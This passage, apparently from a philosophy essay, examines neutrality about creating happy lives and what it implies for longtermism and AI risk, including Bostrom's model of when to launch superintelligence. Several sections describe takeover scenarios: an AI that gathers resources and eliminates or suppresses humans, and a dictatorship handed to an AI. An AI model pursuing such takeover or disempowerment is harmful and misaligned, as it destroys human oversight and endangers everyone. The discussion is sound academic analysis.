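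Vinding mainly objects that MacAskill never asks in the chapter whether happy lives can outweigh extremely bad ones. A person can reject neutrality, believe that every happy life makes the world better, and still deny that any number of them could make up for a life of torment. MacAskill discusses the Repugnant Conclusion at length, but it need not involve any suffering. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that enough lives barely worth living could compensate for any number of hellish ones. Vinding reports that MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his own favoured view.

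A very large civilisation would probably contain many terrible lives, even if they were a tiny fraction of the total. To show that a larger civilisation is better, MacAskill therefore has to show both that happy lives add value and that this value can offset extreme suffering, and refuting neutrality establishes only the first claim. Vinding adds that the calculation behind the low critical level appears to leave out asymmetric views, and that including them could change the result substantially.

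### The four-outcome argument

The discussion that Tremlett hosted also produced a compact argument against neutrality. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, posted it on 17 March 2025. He thought he owed it to Teru Thomas, who might have got it from Tomi Francis. It compares four outcomes for four possible people, where a dash means that the person never exists:

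| Possible person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C seem equally good, since each contains three people at levels 5, 2 and 2. Mogensen wrote that D is better than C because it contains more well-being, but in fact both add up to 9. The argument needs only the premise that D is at least as good as C, which a utilitarian will accept. (Changing the 6 to a 7 would make D better outright.)

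If B were better than A, D would be too, because D is at least as good as C and C is as good as B. But D is A with one more happy person, and by neutrality that addition cannot make it better. So B is not better than A. This is very hard to accept, because B avoids a miserable life and creates two good ones. It should trouble anyone who holds the procreation asymmetry, since on that view the misery is bad and the two good lives are at worst neutral.

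Someone who gives priority to the worst off will reject the premise about C and D and prefer C, because in D Person 2 is miserable so that Person 3 can be very happy. If the neutral range has no upper limit, Mogensen could reply by raising Person 3's well-being until D is better than C. That reply won't work against people who think no amount of happiness for one person could justify making another miserable.

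Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, defends neutrality by holding that which outcome is better depends on which options are available. MacAskill's argument combines comparisons between different pairs of outcomes. If a ranking can change when the options change, the fact that D is at least as good as C when those are the only options implies nothing about a choice between A and B. Lukas Gloor, another participant in the discussion, gave the example of a poor family having a child whom they will raise in hardship. He held that the family does nothing wrong, but that a millionaire who gives a child equally little does, because the millionaire could easily have done better.

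Roberts includes a similar condition in what she calls restricted neutrality. Adding people is neutral only if no available outcome is better still for any of them. This blocks the greediness argument, because Addition is no longer neutral when Levelled is available and would be better for the third person. It also lets her say that a neutral addition leaves the world exactly as good as before, which Broome had thought impossible across a range of levels. But the migraine case remains a problem for her. The two children are different people, since their mother conceives them at different times, and no available outcome is better for the child with migraines. As Roberts states it, the condition therefore allows both births to count as neutral, which again falsely implies that the two outcomes are equally good.

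Mogensen replies that outcomes need not be anybody's options. We can ask which of two worlds would be better if each came about by chance, and then there is no set of options for the answer to depend on. If an extra happy person makes the world better when she comes to exist by chance, it is hard to see why she would not also make it better when someone brings her into existence. St Jules answers that he would apply the same rules to possible outcomes whether or not anyone chooses between them, and he denies that the extra person makes the world better in either case. But he then has to explain which possibilities to compare when nobody is choosing, and there is no obvious answer.

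Obligations can much more naturally depend on the options, as the millionaire's do. St Jules had cited Thomas and Pummer in support of his view, but Mogensen suggested that both might have been describing what we ought to do, not ranking outcomes. St Jules agreed about Pummer but thought that Thomas had taken no position. Mogensen finds neutrality about obligations "a lot more plausible" than neutrality about value, and Broome also allows that the intuition may be defensible in that form. So someone could accept that a universe full of happy people would be better than an empty one and still deny that we have any duty, for their sake, to bring them into existence. To answer that person, a longtermist needs a further argument that we ought to bring about the better outcome.

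## What neutrality implies for risks from AI

Longtermists do not have to refute neutrality if they can find a way to improve the far future that is valuable even if neutrality is true. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) holds that work on AI is one. It concedes that whether preventing extinction does more good than the best ordinary charity may depend on contested views in population ethics. But it argues that the worst outcomes of advanced AI are unlike extinction, because a large population will exist whether or not they happen, and we affect only how well those lives go.

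### A large population either way

Greaves and MacAskill describe two such outcomes. In the first, an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities, gathers resources, and eliminates or permanently suppresses humans to stop them interfering. In the second, an authoritarian country gets superintelligence first. Its leader uses an AI police force and army to end all opposition, and before he dies he hands control to an AI that shares his goals. Software does not age and can copy itself, so either regime could last as long as civilisation does. Almost any goal, from building temples to doing research, is easier with more resources and workers, so both regimes would have reason to settle space and maintain a vast workforce.

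The first scenario is a weak point in this argument, because the workforce might consist almost entirely of AIs. If they feel nothing, a takeover that kills everyone leaves no well-being behind, so someone who is neutral about additional people should view it as they view extinction. Greaves and MacAskill reply that leading theories of mind allow for conscious software, which would plausibly matter morally. That makes a sentient workforce possible, but it is no reason to expect the machines an AI builds for its own purposes to be sentient. The dictatorship is the stronger example, since a dictator may well want human followers.

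A second difficulty is that the two futures would contain different people. Narrow person-affecting views treat any two outcomes with different populations as incomparable, which implies that a miserable dictatorship is no worse than a free society with other members. Greaves and MacAskill reject these views as implausible for this reason. They prefer "wide" views, which match each member of the smaller population with a member of the larger one and compare their well-being pair by pair. This approach seems right, and Broome's definition of neutrality doesn't rule it out.

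The argument also needs the two populations to be roughly the same size, and this is a bigger assumption than it looks. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill set aside "critical range" views, which are a way of making Broome's neutral range precise. On these views, each life adds its well-being minus some critical level, and one outcome is better than another only if it comes out ahead at every critical level in the range. Let the range run from 0 to 10, and suppose that a takeover leaves a trillion people at level 2 where there would have been a trillion at level 8. The better future is ahead by 6 trillion at every critical level. But if it would have contained five trillion people at level 8, the result changes:

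| Critical level | Takeover: 1 trillion people at level 2 | No takeover: 5 trillion people at level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 10 | −8 trillion | −10 trillion |

The two levels rank the futures differently, so neither future is better, although everyone in one of them is four times as well off. This is the greediness that Broome complained of. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates suggest that population sizes could differ by far more than a factor of five. They put the number of future lives in a settled Milky Way at 10³⁶ if life stays biological and 10⁴⁵ if it becomes digital, and a takeover could easily determine which we get. Their argument works for someone who combines neutrality with a wide view, but not for everyone who finds neutrality attractive.

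### What $100 buys if only living people count

Even if AI takeover were no different from extinction, it would kill the people alive today. We can use Greaves and MacAskill's figures to check how much this matters. Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove 1% of that risk. So $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by 10⁻¹². On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

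Greaves and MacAskill do not repeat the calculation for the eight billion people now alive, but it takes only one more multiplication. The table gives the results for AI and for their two other examples, strengthening health systems against pandemics and detecting the remaining large asteroids.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved, counting 10²⁴ future people | Lives saved, counting only people now alive |
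|---|---|---|
| AI safety, at 0.1% risk | 1 trillion | 0.008 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 0.0000016 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.0000000024 |
| Bednets | – | 0.025 |

For the same money, all three save far more lives than bednets if future people count, but fewer if they don't. When only present people count, AI safety still saves a third as many lives as bednets, while asteroid detection saves a ten-millionth as many. The pandemic figure is too low because it leaves out pandemics that kill millions without causing extinction. The 0.1% estimate of AI risk was also meant to be very cautious. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%, and at that level $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as bednets. AI safety and bednets save the same number of lives at a risk of about 0.3%. Bednets mainly save small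 children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so comparing life-years instead would raise this threshold to perhaps 0.5%.

These inputs date from 2021, when the only major foundation focusing on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill say that this neglect is crucial to their argument. The field has grown since, so the next $1 billion would probably achieve less, but many people now put the risk well above 0.1%. The assumption about what the money achieves is less well supported than the one about the risk, since Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard evidence for it. At a risk of 5%, $1 billion would have to avert only about 0.06% of catastrophes to match bednets, but nobody has shown that a given $1 billion would do even that.

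Gregory Lewis attempted this kind of estimate in 2018. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* starts from the 7.6 billion premature deaths that extinction would have caused at the time, and suggests that even fairly small reductions in the risk could be highly cost-effective. But Lewis doubted that reducing existential risk would be the best use of money on a person-affecting view. On the figures above, it could be the best use only for risk from AI, and only if that risk is at least several times the cautious estimate.

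### The asymmetry and bad futures

Under the procreation asymmetry, the far future still matters enormously because of the bad lives in it. Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, gives the example of infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children and affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. If 10¹⁶ people are yet to be born, about 31 billion of them would have the disease at that rate. Reducing the rate by little more than a quarter would spare more children than there are people alive today. The argument assumes that each additional miserable life is as bad as the last. Mogensen concludes that the total view gives more importance to preventing extinction, while the asymmetry gives priority to preventing suffering on an astronomical scale.

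An online essay, *The asymmetry and the far future*, extends the reasoning to AI. It argues that someone might create a great many suffering machines, by accident or by design, and that even a small chance of this outweighs anything we could do for the present generation. The essay addresses people who cite neutrality as a reason to work on global poverty instead of the far future. Most of them also accept the asymmetry, so they cannot ignore the far future.

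Applied to AI, the asymmetry produces a strange ranking. The worst outcome is a regime that runs on the labour of miserable digital minds. A flourishing human civilisation across the galaxy is also very bad because a small share of its lives are terrible, as in Beckstead's Mostly Good or Extinction. An AI that kills everyone and fills space with unfeeling machinery is the best of the three if the suffering of so many future people outweighs eight billion deaths. The essay calls the asymmetry very implausible and says that such implications arguably count strongly against it.

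The asymmetry does not imply that people who believe in it should try to raise extinction risk. Raising it now might forfeit a better opportunity to prevent suffering later, and commenters on the essay added that it would be extremely uncooperative towards everyone with other values. Another commenter pointed out that if neutrality is greedy, good lives might cancel out the bad ones, in which case a mostly happy future would not be bad overall. The asymmetry most plausibly supports work to prevent the first outcome, the one with the miserable workforce. Greaves and MacAskill's argument supports that work too, since they point out that making a long future less bad is worthwhile even if it would have been better to have no future at all.

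MacAskill has since argued that longtermists should do more of this work whatever they think of neutrality. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which he co-wrote, attacks Bostrom's rule that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It divides the benefit of an action into two parts:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Here *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian control. If a future without the government is worth 1, the first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second is a loss of 0.05, but under Bostrom's rule, we should still create the government.

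If the catastrophe is extinction, neutrality removes future people's share of the first part. It leaves the second part in place, provided that the future is worse because people's lives go worse and not because fewer people exist. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests actions that include delaying advanced AI by international agreement, preventing any one country or company from dominating it, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. People on both sides of the dispute over neutrality could support these actions. However, the case for them depends on the prediction that decisions made this century could become effectively permanent, which is hard to test.

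### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Neutrality also affects how fast AI development should go. Bostrom had noticed in 2003 that people now alive have an interest in speed, and his 2026 paper on superintelligence turns this into a model. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

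(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, it would fall to 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of the people who are waiting die. His formula gives these results:

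| Risk if launched now | Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |

In the last row, progress is too slow to justify waiting. The risk falls by only 1% of its value each year, so a year's delay loses more lives than it saves. The formula implies that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to a certain level, which depends on the speed of progress but not on the initial risk. That level is about 19% when progress is 10% a year, 32% at 5% and 69% at 1%.

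Bostrom adds many complications. Caring less about later years usually makes the best delay longer, and expecting a much better life after the launch makes it shorter. He also thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. So for many settings, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

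In the paper, he considers only the interests of existing people, leaves out digital minds that might matter morally, and treats the launch date as something a single decision-maker could set. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in discussion he has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. Death is also the worst outcome in the model, and including takeovers that leave people alive in lasting misery would make early launches look worse.

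### Consent, preferences and the 97%

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks the agreement of a solid majority is a reasonable minimum. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He rejects as paternalistic the idea of launching anyway on the ground that people misunderstand their own interests.

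His third objection is that many people, himself included, care about future generations, and the model leaves this out. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for those already alive. Someone who accepts neutrality can make this objection, because if living people want humanity to continue, its end frustrates their wishes, whether or not the missing generations are a loss in themselves. Even a modest concern changes the results a lot. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, then by Bostrom's formula they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

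A reader of the paper raised a more disturbing objection. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can also represent the expected fraction of the population that dies. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second monstrous. Yet the first is worse if we care at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

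Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The second deal would also leave people with radically unequal lifespans, which some egalitarians would consider a drawback. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem, though with smaller numbers, such as the 32% in the table.

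Most of the horror comes from adding up life-years across people and ignoring who gets them. The total view does this too, so the only part of the objection specific to neutrality is the claim that the two deals are equally bad. Someone who is neutral about future people can still prefer the second deal because they think, as Frick does, that humanity has final value, or because living people want humanity to survive. But they cannot prefer it for the descendants' sake.

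### Whether extinction by superintelligence would be bad

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On "equivalence views", which Torres favours, only the process can be bad. On these views, there would be nothing to regret if a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by good arguments, to stop having children. Killing more than eight billion people would be the worst possible catastrophe, and knowing that everything was ending might cause a despair that other disasters do not. On "further-loss views", humanity's absence would also be bad. On "pro-extinctionist views", it would be an improvement, though most pro-extinctionists condemn killing as a means to it. Torres doubts the predictions of AI doom but thinks an equivalence theorist has very strong reasons to prevent such a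 catastrophe.

Torres also points out that people who agree on preventing "human extinction" may not want the same thing. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. If an AI with that status counted as our descendant, it could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction in their sense.
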